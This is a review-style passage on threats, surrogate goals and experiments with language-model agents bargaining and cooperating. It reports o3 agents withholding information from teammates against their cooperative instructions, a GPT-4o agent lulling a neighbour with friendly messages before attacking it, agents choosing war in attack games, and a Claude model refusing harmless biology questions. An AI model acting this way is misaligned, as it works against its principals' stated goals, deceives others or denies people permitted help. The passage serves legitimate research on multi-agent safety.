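If two agents' utility functions never differ by more than e on any outcome, carrying out a threat that would badly hurt the victim would also badly hurt the agent making it. If carrying out A's threat would lower B's utility by h, it would lower A's own utility by at least h − 2e.

1. If A doesn't carry out the threat, A's score for the resulting world is at least B's score minus e.
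2. If A does carry it out, A's score for the resulting world is at most B's score plus e.
3. The difference between B's two scores is h, so A loses at least h − 2e.

With e at 0.02, carrying out a threat that would leave B 0.5 worse off would leave A at least 0.46 worse off. A could gain at most 0.02 by getting its way, because neither agent's stake can exceed e. To make the threat worthwhile, A would have to be about 96% sure that B would give in.

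However, B has little to lose by giving in, and it probably should if it believes that A has committed itself to the threat. So similarity doesn't rule out threats that work, but it limits what the victim gives up and makes carrying out a threat disastrous for both. The bound is also uninformative for small threats. If h is less than 2e, A might lose nothing by carrying out the threat, though B then loses less than 0.04.

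Agents that are similar only in a looser sense have less protection against threats. In Tomasik's model of values as arrows, the middle course lies halfway between A's favourite world and B's. A world equally far on the other side of A's favourite is just as good for A as the middle course but worse for B. If A can create that world, it can threaten to do so, and carrying out the threat would leave it no worse off than the middle course would.

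| Angle between the agents | Middle course, for each | Threatened world, for A | Threatened world, for B | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.966 | 0.03 |
| 20° | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.866 | 0.12 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |

At 20 degrees, B loses about twice as much as it would if A's favourite world replaced its own. An agent looking for a good threat searches for the outcomes on which the two disagree most, so strong optimisation can produce a severe threat even when their values differ only modestly. An agent searching for the world it likes best has no such reason to look for disagreement.

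The protection fails completely where Bob cares about something and Alice is indifferent to it, such as animal suffering. They might agree about every world without animal suffering, but e also has to cover the worlds Alice could threaten to create, which makes e enormous. If mistreating animals took a thousandth of her resources, she could do Bob great harm while losing almost nothing by her own standards.

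Annie and Bob, who worship different gods, are exposed to threats in the same way, because Annie loses nothing when somebody desecrates the temples of Bob's god. Agents that agree about morality but serve different principals are also exposed. If A doesn't care what happens to B's principal, A can threaten that person without endangering anything A values.

### Giving threats a harmless target

One defence against threats is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal an agent adopts so that others will threaten that instead of something its principal cares about. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob could make his agent mind Alice burning $100 as much as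 it minds the advertisements. Alice would then have the same chance of getting what she wants by threatening to burn the money, and if she carried out that threat, Bob's business would be unharmed.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether the models gave in equally often to both. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure with three steps:

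1. The model decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

The researchers also checked whether the models became worse at other tasks or started trying to save money from being burned when nobody had made a threat. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. Before the main tests, the researchers found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so they had to instruct the models not to.

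A surrogate goal works only if the other side believes the agent has it. Also, if Bob's agent reacts equally to harmful and harmless threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless kind, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful kind.

A surrogate goal can't help much when two agents' scores never differ by more than e. Carrying out the substitute threat should lower A's score as much as carrying out the original would, without harming B. But anything that lowers A's score by k lowers B's by at least k − 2e, by the same three steps as before. If A burned money it would otherwise have spent on things both agents value, B would lose almost as much as A. Surrogate goals are more useful where similarity gives no protection. Carrying out Alice's threat against the animals would take only a thousandth of her resources, so Bob would lose very little if she burned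 those resources instead.

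## How do language-model agents bargain when their interests differ?

The agents in the arguments so far calculate their payoffs exactly. Language models bargain by writing messages to each other, and researchers have run thousands of negotiations between them. The main question here is whether more capable models reach more of the deals that would benefit both sides.

A more capable agent might only win a larger share of a deal that would have happened anyway. If a seller won't take less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer won't pay more than $100, any price in between gives them the same combined gain, or *surplus*, of $40. They lose that surplus only if they fail to agree. When a deal has several terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty, they can also agree to one deal when both would have preferred another.

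### A market run by Claude agents

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let the company's Claude models trade belongings on their behalf. Claude first asked each employee what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents, with $100 each to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

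The researchers ran three more copies of the market for comparison. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. In these mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. An item was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, though that difference was not statistically significant.

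The extra deals may not have raised the market's total. If an Opus agent buys a snowboard that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, the deal only moves from one person to another. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, with 186 in the real market and an average of about 199 in the three copies. The comparison is rough because one copy also used only Opus, but the totals don't show that stronger agents found more deals overall.

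The effect on prices was clearer. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same person's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated price differences could be a little high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

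People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Deals by Opus and Haiku agents got fairness ratings of 4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively also made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions.

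The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. The experiment shows that agents can close many small deals when nobody has much reason to be difficult.

### Haggling over a price

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which paired five models from 2025 in every combination and ran 15,000 negotiations. Each side had a secret limit on the price it could accept, and two-thirds of the products had a price that would benefit both sides.

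OpenAI's reasoning model o3 closed the highest share of these deals, 98.0% as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller. It also got the largest share of the surplus, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. When selling, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then lowered its price quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed only 86.4% of the possible deals and got 24% of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded slowly as a seller, had the lowest deal rate in that role, 91.7%.

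The models' rates of closing deals differed most where there was least room for error. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed about 80% of possible deals in its worst price tier and 90% in the highest, where the range of acceptable prices tends to be wider. In every tier, o3 closed between 97% and 99%. This fits the bargaining model, in which mistakes are more dangerous when the range of acceptable deals is narrow.

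More deals are not always better, because a more capable agent can persuade a weaker one to accept a deal it should refuse. For a third of the products, every possible price meant a loss for at least one side. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases, despite instructions not to.

Newer models now differ little in how often they reach deals. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each. The opponent was always the same simulator, which followed fixed rules and used a language model only to phrase its messages. Twelve models closed at least 95% of the possible deals and almost never agreed to a price when no deal could benefit both sides. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

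The table gives some of the results. The share of the surplus counts failed talks as zero.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Agent's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |
| Simple fixed rule | 99.9% | 39% |

The fixed rule in the last row moves 30% of the way towards its limit with every offer. It closes as many deals as the best language model, so agreeing on a single price takes little skill, at least against this simulated opponent. The opponent never walked away from a profitable offer, but a real rival might, out of pride or as a tactic. Once a model can close nearly every deal, further ability mostly changes how the two sides divide the money.

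### Deals with more than one term

Capability matters more to the joint gain when the agents have to decide the other terms of the deal as well as its price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a manufacturer selling to a shop. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60, so a profitable deal always exists. The best quantity depends on demand, which only the shop knows. Average demand is equally likely to be 80 units or 40.

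The study tested nine models, one per tier from each of three companies. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. It compared the models with a Bayesian benchmark, a pair of ideal agents that draw the right conclusion from every offer and respond in the best way. This pair always reaches a deal, in 1.25 rounds on average. The table shows results for models that bargained with copies of themselves.

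| Agents | Deals closed | Surplus achieved | Average rounds | Surplus after discounting for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Flagship models | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% |

Stronger models reached more of the joint gain. Most of the gain that the models missed was lost through deals with poor terms, and about a quarter was lost through failed talks. Baseline models accepted deals that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, even though they were instructed to refuse such deals. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Nearly all the loss-making deals came from two older models that don't reason before they answer.

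Each round of delay reduced an agent's gain by between 10% and 60%, and each agent was told its own rate. After this discount, shown in the last column, the flagships did no better than the baseline models because they took longer to agree. Liang and Xu treat the discount as a stress test, since a round between language models lasts only seconds. The discount would matter in a dispute that did damage during the talks.

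Part of the delay came from sellers' opening offers. An ideal seller chooses its offers so that the buyer's reply reveals the level of demand. The models usually opened with about 60 units, the average of the two levels, and then adjusted. Buyers with high demand sometimes pretended to have low demand so they would pay less. When GPT-5.2 used more computation to reason, it agreed sooner, but the total surplus stayed about the same.

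Negotiations didn't break down when a stronger model was paired with a weaker one. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini reached a deal in all 480 of their negotiations, with about as much total surplus as pairs of identical models. The split depended on which model was selling. The seller earned $931 on average when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini and $680 when the roles were reversed. Among models from different companies, strength was a poor guide to how much a model would get. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two flagships, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%.

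The models also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's predicted share was about 13%, but it received 40%. With the positions reversed, the buyer's predicted share was 91%, but it received 71%. If agents share a tendency towards equal division, they may avoid some disputes over what is fair, though the side with the stronger position gets less than it otherwise would.

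### Knowing what the other side wants

When there are more terms to negotiate, the agents can gain by conceding what matters little to them in return for what matters a lot. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random and gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

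The table shows results for Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations in each row. An agent scores 0 at the point where it would walk away and 1 for its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

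A seller that knew the buyer's priorities did worse than one that didn't, and the buyer did better. The informed seller correctly named those priorities early in its written reasoning, but then gave the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price was about the same whether the seller or the buyer gave way on the car's model or interior.

The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. An opening offer carries little information about which deal is best for both, so agents that stay close to it will often miss better deals.

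The researchers then made the agents write down, before every offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in return. This didn't bring the deals closer to the Pareto frontier. When the agents knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

Each agent's walk-away point was the worst contract it could sign, so nearly every failure wasted a deal that would have benefited both. The failure rates are too noisy to show much about what causes the failures. The same set-up, with neither side informed, failed 13 times in 100 in one experiment and 5 times in 100 in another. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, behaved similarly, but both models date from 2025 and the study doesn't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

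Work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that stronger models may be better at acting on definite facts about a rival, while still struggling with uncertain ones. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the opponent's true price limit, urgency and attitude closed the whole gap between its results and the best possible ones. Giving it the exact probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to those values closed only about 1% of the gap. GPT-4o-mini gained very little even from the true values. The test involved only a price, however, and the other side's price limit is much easier to exploit than a list of ten priorities.

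People also miss joint gains. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain and groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) achieved 62%. Programs written specially for the game achieved 74% to 80% across its versions.

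The language models made cautious, generous offers, which the others usually accepted. The special programs made selfish offers that the others often rejected, but they learned something from each rejection about what the others valued. In the supply-chain study, flagship models also took more rounds than weaker ones and found better deals. Some haggling is a search for better deals, and agents that agree at once may stop before they find the best one.

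### Training an agent to hold out

A developer may want its agent to win a larger share, but pushing for one can reduce the number of deals. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. They then had the models negotiate against GPT-4.1, using reinforcement learning to reward good results.

Imitation training roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in the deals they reached. But the larger model, when selling to GPT-4.1, went from closing 97% of possible deals to 49%, which eliminated half of the joint gain. The seller was probably worse off too. Before training, it got 39% of the surplus in the deals it closed, or about 38% of all the surplus available. Afterwards, its share in any price tier was at most 68%, so it got no more than about 34% of the surplus available.

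Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's deal rate as a seller to 99%, but its share fell back to 40%. The model earned no reward for walking away, even when that was the right choice, so it learned to close deals. The same incentive made the smaller model more likely to sell at a loss. When no price could benefit both sides, it did so in 6.5% of negotiations with an unfamiliar opponent, compared with 4% before any training.

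This pilot study used only two models and one training opponent, but it shows that the number of deals agents reach depends on what their developers reward as well as how capable the agents are. A developer that rewarded only the agent's share of closed deals could produce a stubborn agent that leaves both sides much worse off.

### A confidential go-between

Much of the waste in these experiments comes from information that only one side has. A trusted third party could collect it from both. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested this with people rather than AI agents. Pairs of volunteers negotiated the sale of an imaginary web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and drafted a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

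People have a reason to be honest once they have a deal to fall back on. While the price is still open, a buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it, because the seller could charge more. Once the two have a fallback deal, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline, and the seller may also want a quick sale.

Both people accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs, and the price stayed the same in 73 of the 75. The model mostly added terms that people had left out, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Participants who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who didn't. An earlier system suggested improvements based on preferences people had entered beforehand, but only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved their deal, according to a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite.

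Acceptance suggests each side thought the new deal was no worse, but nobody scored the deals independently. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention, which the other participants didn't get.

GPT-4.1 was a mediocre bargainer in the price experiments, so a model apparently doesn't have to be good at haggling to act as the go-between. But the method can only improve an existing deal, so it can't help two sides that have failed to agree on a price, which is the more dangerous situation. AI agents would also need some assurance that the go-between would keep their secrets.

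### Attack or restraint

In the experiments above, the worst result was usually no deal or a bad one. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave agents the option of attacking. In each period, two agents chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes for each agent, from best to worst:

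1. It attacks while the other does nothing.
2. Neither attacks.
3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing while the other attacks.

The outcomes are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but there is a chance of continued peace if both hold back. Each game lasted at most ten periods, though the agents usually didn't know that. Chupilkin ran each of four kinds of game 80 times, 20 times with each of four models.

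| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 | 52% |
| Three agents | 81% | 59 of 65 | 78% |
| Agents know there are ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 | 65% |
| Agents can send messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 21% |

War was certain when the agents knew which period would be the last. In the last period an agent has no future peace to protect, so it should attack. If both agents will attack in the tenth and final period, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Several agents wrote out this reasoning before they attacked. Game theorists would call it correct, but it left both agents worse off than peace would have.

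Letting the agents send messages reduced war by 22.5 percentage points, but the content of the messages can't explain much of that. The agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second period, and almost all the wars began in the first, with or without messaging. First-period wars fell from 51 without messaging to 33 with it. Perhaps the prospect of talking made the agents expect restraint, or the mention of messages in the instructions made the game seem more cooperative.

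The models differed widely in how often they went to war. Across all four versions of the game, GPT-5 ended up at war in 96% of games, Gemini in 85%, GPT-5 Mini in 75% and Claude Sonnet in 32.5%. Sonnet had no wars in the basic game or the game with messages, but always went to war when it knew how many periods there were. GPT-5 fought more often than GPT-5 Mini, so greater capability didn't guarantee peace, but one pair of models from the same company is too little evidence to conclude that greater capability makes war more likely.

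The agents in each game ran on the same model, so similarity between them didn't prevent war either. They couldn't make binding promises, and theory gives little reason to expect smarter agents to do better without them. Chupilkin also ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values, so an agent couldn't tell whether a successful attack was slightly or vastly better than peace. In the bargaining model, that difference often decides whether attacking is worthwhile.

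### How far apart were the agents' interests?

None of these experiments deliberately varied how similar the two agents' values were. A buyer and seller have exactly opposed interests within the range of prices both can accept, however wide that range is. In the car negotiations, random priorities must have made some pairs more alike than others, but Cosentino and colleagues report averages over all pairs. The attack game used the same ranking every time.

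The experiments therefore can't show whether agents with a small stake fight less than agents with a large one. A direct test could vary the agents' priorities step by step, from identical to opposed, while keeping everything else the same. It could also separately vary how much the agents lose if bargaining fails, since the theory's predictions concern the ratio of the two.

The agents' goals also came from their instructions. An agent told to value a car at $40,000 loses nothing if the talks fail, and its behaviour may depend more on habits from training than on the goal it was given. The large differences between companies' models under the same instructions support this. For example, Claude Sonnet's restraint in the basic attack game might come from training to be cooperative, in which case it is weak evidence of how an agent would pursue a goal of its own.

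Project Deal was the only test in which goods changed hands because of what AI agents agreed, and the median price was just $12. In the other tests, a failed negotiation had no consequences for the agents outside the game. People who bargain over wars or companies have reasons to bluff, delay and prepare for failure, but those reasons hardly arise when two programs negotiate over a used bicycle.

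## Do language-model agents cooperate when their goals match or nearly match?

In the bargaining tests, one agent's gain was usually the other's loss, at least over price. Agents that share a goal should have much less trouble cooperating, and agents whose goals differ slightly should fall in between. Experiments only partly support this, because agents with the same instructions don't always act on them.

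### Ten copies with one goal

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of one model work in an imaginary company. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. A public directory showed which agent held each piece. The agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue and to cooperate.

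The best policy is to ask for everything you lack, send everything others ask for, and submit each task as soon as you can. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table shows each model's results as a share of that maximum, averaged over repeated games.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
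| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 is a stronger model than o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks. Across the eight models, the correlation between performance and general capability, as measured by people's ratings of chatbot answers, was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, so capability may still make a difference. But the results show that a strong model can do very badly at an easy shared task.

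The last two columns come from a test that separates unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, software sent every necessary request, so the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it no longer had to ask, so its main weakness was requesting information. The models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, completing over 90% of the possible tasks when software did the sharing but under 20% when sharing was up to them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models were withholding information.

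### Different values or a misunderstanding?

An agent that cares about the group's revenue has good reason to send information, and even one that cares only about its own revenue has no direct reason to refuse. An agent has a reason to withhold information if it wants to outdo the others or treats information as something to trade.

The agents' private notes suggest that o3 was often trying to trade, although the game had no market. A keyword search of 8,807 notes found explicit talk of withholding, bargaining or putting oneself first in 39% of o3's notes, and in none by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". An o3 agent also planned to wait for replies before sending anything so that it could keep what it needed, even though senders always kept their copies.

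One remedy paid an agent $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it sent. This nearly tripled o3's output, to 49% of the ceiling, as one would expect if o3 had been pursuing its own revenue and had seen no reason to help. A second remedy left the payoffs unchanged and spelled out the three steps of the best policy. It raised o3's output by 83%, and it worked slightly better than the payments for GPT-5-mini and o3-mini.

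If a model had wanted something other than the group's success, explaining how to achieve that success should not have helped so much. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, at least, more likely failed to work out what the stated goal required. The evidence for o3 is mixed. It responded most to the money, but selfishness can't explain why, in the normal game, it submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, since submitting them would have earned money for itself as well as the group.

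The automated requests may have caused some of o3-mini's trouble, perhaps by making it lose track. In the normal game it answered 95% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. When software sent the requests, the number of messages per completed task rose fivefold, and o3-mini answered fewer requests and submitted fewer of the tasks it could have finished.

The agents could also see a board listing everyone's revenue, so they may have treated the task as a contest. Hiding the board, the public notices and the agents' own earlier notes raised output by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 29% for o3-mini, but made no clear difference for o3.

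All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment exposes the bargaining model's assumption that agents act on their utility functions. These agents' instructions gave them no stake in any disagreement, yet some wasted most of their potential output.

### Agreeing without talking

Agents that are willing to cooperate still have to settle on the same plan. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (November 2026), Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek tested whether copies of a model could do this without discussion. Two to six simulated robots each had to reach a different goal on a grid, and the team's objective was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. Each robot had its own copy of the model, which ranked the goals. If two robots chose the same goal, each copy separately named the robot that should have it.

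Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Robot 1 is nearer to G, but if it goes there, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 goes to G and robot 1 goes to H, both arrive within 5 steps. The copies therefore have to agree on who goes where and choose the better option.

Seven small models that anyone can download faced 8,511 such conflicts in total. Five of them agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and the best, Gemma 4 12B, did so 99% of the time. Its teams finished in 13.8 steps on average, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment. Llama 3.1 8B agreed only 61% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from two robots guessing.

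The conditions favoured agreement. The copies ran on a setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible. Their prompts all listed the payoffs and described the other agents as identical models, differing only in which robot each copy spoke for. Asking two copies was therefore close to asking one model the same question twice. Models from different companies would lack this advantage, even if they shared the goal just as fully.

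Larger groups make coordination harder. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents from 10 to 20, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% of the ceiling to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks with 20 agents than with 10.

### Cautious and bold partners

Another study from November 2026, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues), gave partners the same rewards but different attitudes to risk. It used a foraging game with nine locations, where those further out offered more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator. Agents played first alone and then in pairs. Partners chose locations separately, foraged at the midpoint of their choices, and shared the gains and losses equally. The 800 agents all ran on Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold. The researchers compared them with 764 people who had played the same game.

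On average, the agents moved towards each other, as people do, although an agent could have pulled the midpoint towards its own favourite spot by moving further from its partner. This helped pairs of one bold and one cautious agent. They earned about as much per round as two bold agents, and the predator caught them 42% of the time, compared with 56% for two bold agents.

The agents reached this compromise differently from people. The more cautious agent conceded more, whereas among people the bolder partner did. People moved further when they were far from their partner, and they responded to the partner's latest move. The agents adjusted only slightly to the distance and showed no detectable response to the latest move. In a statistical model of their choices, the agents' average weight on the partner's outcome was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people, and about four in ten agents placed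 no positive weight on it.

Okada and colleagues also found that agents were more willing to compromise when it increased their own rewards. In this game, moderate locations often gave high rewards, so an agent could move towards its partner without caring about the partner. Such agents might stop compromising in a game where it didn't increase their rewards. The study used only one model, and agents that act out an attitude to risk may be more rigid than people who really have one.

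### When one agent has more to gain

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to varying the difference between two agents step by step. In one of its games, each agent chooses how many units to buy, and the price of a unit equals the number of units all agents buy. An agent's profit is the number of units it buys multiplied by what a unit is worth to it minus the price of a unit, with the subtraction done first.

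If a unit is worth 15 to each of two agents and both act selfishly, each buys 5 and earns a profit of 25. If both buy only 3.75, each earns about 28. The agents began by buying 5. One cut its purchase in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were buying 3.75. When the researchers made one player buy more, the agent playing against it retaliated, then forgave once that player cut back sharply. The agent turned selfish near the end of the game.

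The researchers then made a unit worth more to one agent than to the other. The agents still behaved alike and held back when the gap was small, but each played selfishly when it was large, and the change was sudden. The paper describes this in a few sentences and doesn't state how large the gap was when behaviour changed.

A calculation suggests one reason for a sudden change. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit is worth 15 to A and 14 to B.

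| Arrangement | A's quantity | B's quantity | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish play | 5.33 | 4.33 | 28.4 | 18.8 |
| Equal quantities | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 24.4 |
| Unequal quantities | 4.3 | 3.1 | 32.7 | 20.5 |

In the second row, the agents buy the equal quantities that suit A best, yet A still does slightly better by playing selfishly. This happens whenever the gap is more than about 6% of what a unit is worth to A. Both agents do better in the third row than by playing selfishly, but to find it they have to stop assuming that fairness means buying the same amount. The agents' written reasoning relied heavily on fairness, and Yao and colleagues think agents try to match each other until matching becomes too expensive. If so, the agents stopped cooperating while deals that would have benefited both were still available.

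The prompts also strongly affected how the agents played. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit played selfishly. Those whose instructions mentioned several rounds but gave no advice changed their choices very slowly. The published example of a cooperative prompt comes from a second game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource. It explains that everyone gains if all lower their bids together, and it gives the agent almost a complete strategy, which is to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. With more than two agents, cooperation broke down if they could see only the total of everyone's choices.

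Almost all of these results come from one model, Gemini Pro, though the researchers report that others behaved similarly. The experiment also varied how equal the agents' positions were, not how similar their goals were. Whether the gap was large or small, each agent wanted profit only for itself and didn't care what the other wanted.

### The same values but separate interests

Agents can have identical values and still be rivals, like the two perfect egoists in Carlsmith's example. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a community where this happened. Twenty-five agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, worked in three factories and had to consume resources every day to survive. They could send messages, give resources away or attack each other. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time in some or all of the agents.

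The content of the agents' shared values mattered a great deal. When every agent lacked benevolence, the population soon collapsed, even though the agents' values were as alike as before. One agent, for example, sent friendly messages to a weaker neighbour to lower its guard, then attacked. When every agent had strengthened benevolence, they shared resources and the community was stable.

The researchers also varied how many agents had the changed value. Removing benevolence from about a quarter of the agents was enough to make survival drop abruptly. Strengthening the desire for power had a similar effect only when about three-quarters of the agents were changed. The exact thresholds depend on the model, and the researchers deliberately made resources scarce, so a community with more resources might have coped better.

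Models also differ widely in how much they cooperate with copies of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where interests conflict by design. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested nine models by placing 625 copies of a model on a grid, where each copy played repeatedly with its neighbours for its own points. Llama 4, the model closest to human players, cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

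### How alike are the values of today's models?

If powerful AI systems from different companies had nearly the same values, arguments about small value differences would apply directly to them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models' values are becoming more alike. The researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They used these choices to estimate a utility function for each model. More capable models had more consistent preferences and more similar utility functions. The researchers suspect the similarity arises because companies train their models on much the same text.

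Two later studies also found close agreement between models' values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 realistic dilemmas and found that the values favoured by each pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the most capable models' values were tightly clustered, while smaller models' values were more scattered. But successive models from the same company could still differ.

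*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences between models. The study examined the written rules that developers train their models to follow, using over 300,000 generated requests in which two worthwhile values conflict. In one, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from four developers responded very differently to more than 70,000 of these requests. Claude models tended to emphasise ethical responsibility, while Gemini models tended to emphasise emotional depth and OpenAI's models efficiency.

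The requests were deliberately hard, so this doesn't mean that models disagree about a quarter of ordinary questions. Some of the divergence also didn't come from values, as when one Claude model refused harmless biology questions because of a separate safety filter. But the difficult cases may be the relevant ones, because strong optimisation would also lead agents into unusual trade-offs. In medicine, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found substantial differences between leading models' priorities, and no evidence that these varied less than the priorities of a panel of doctors.

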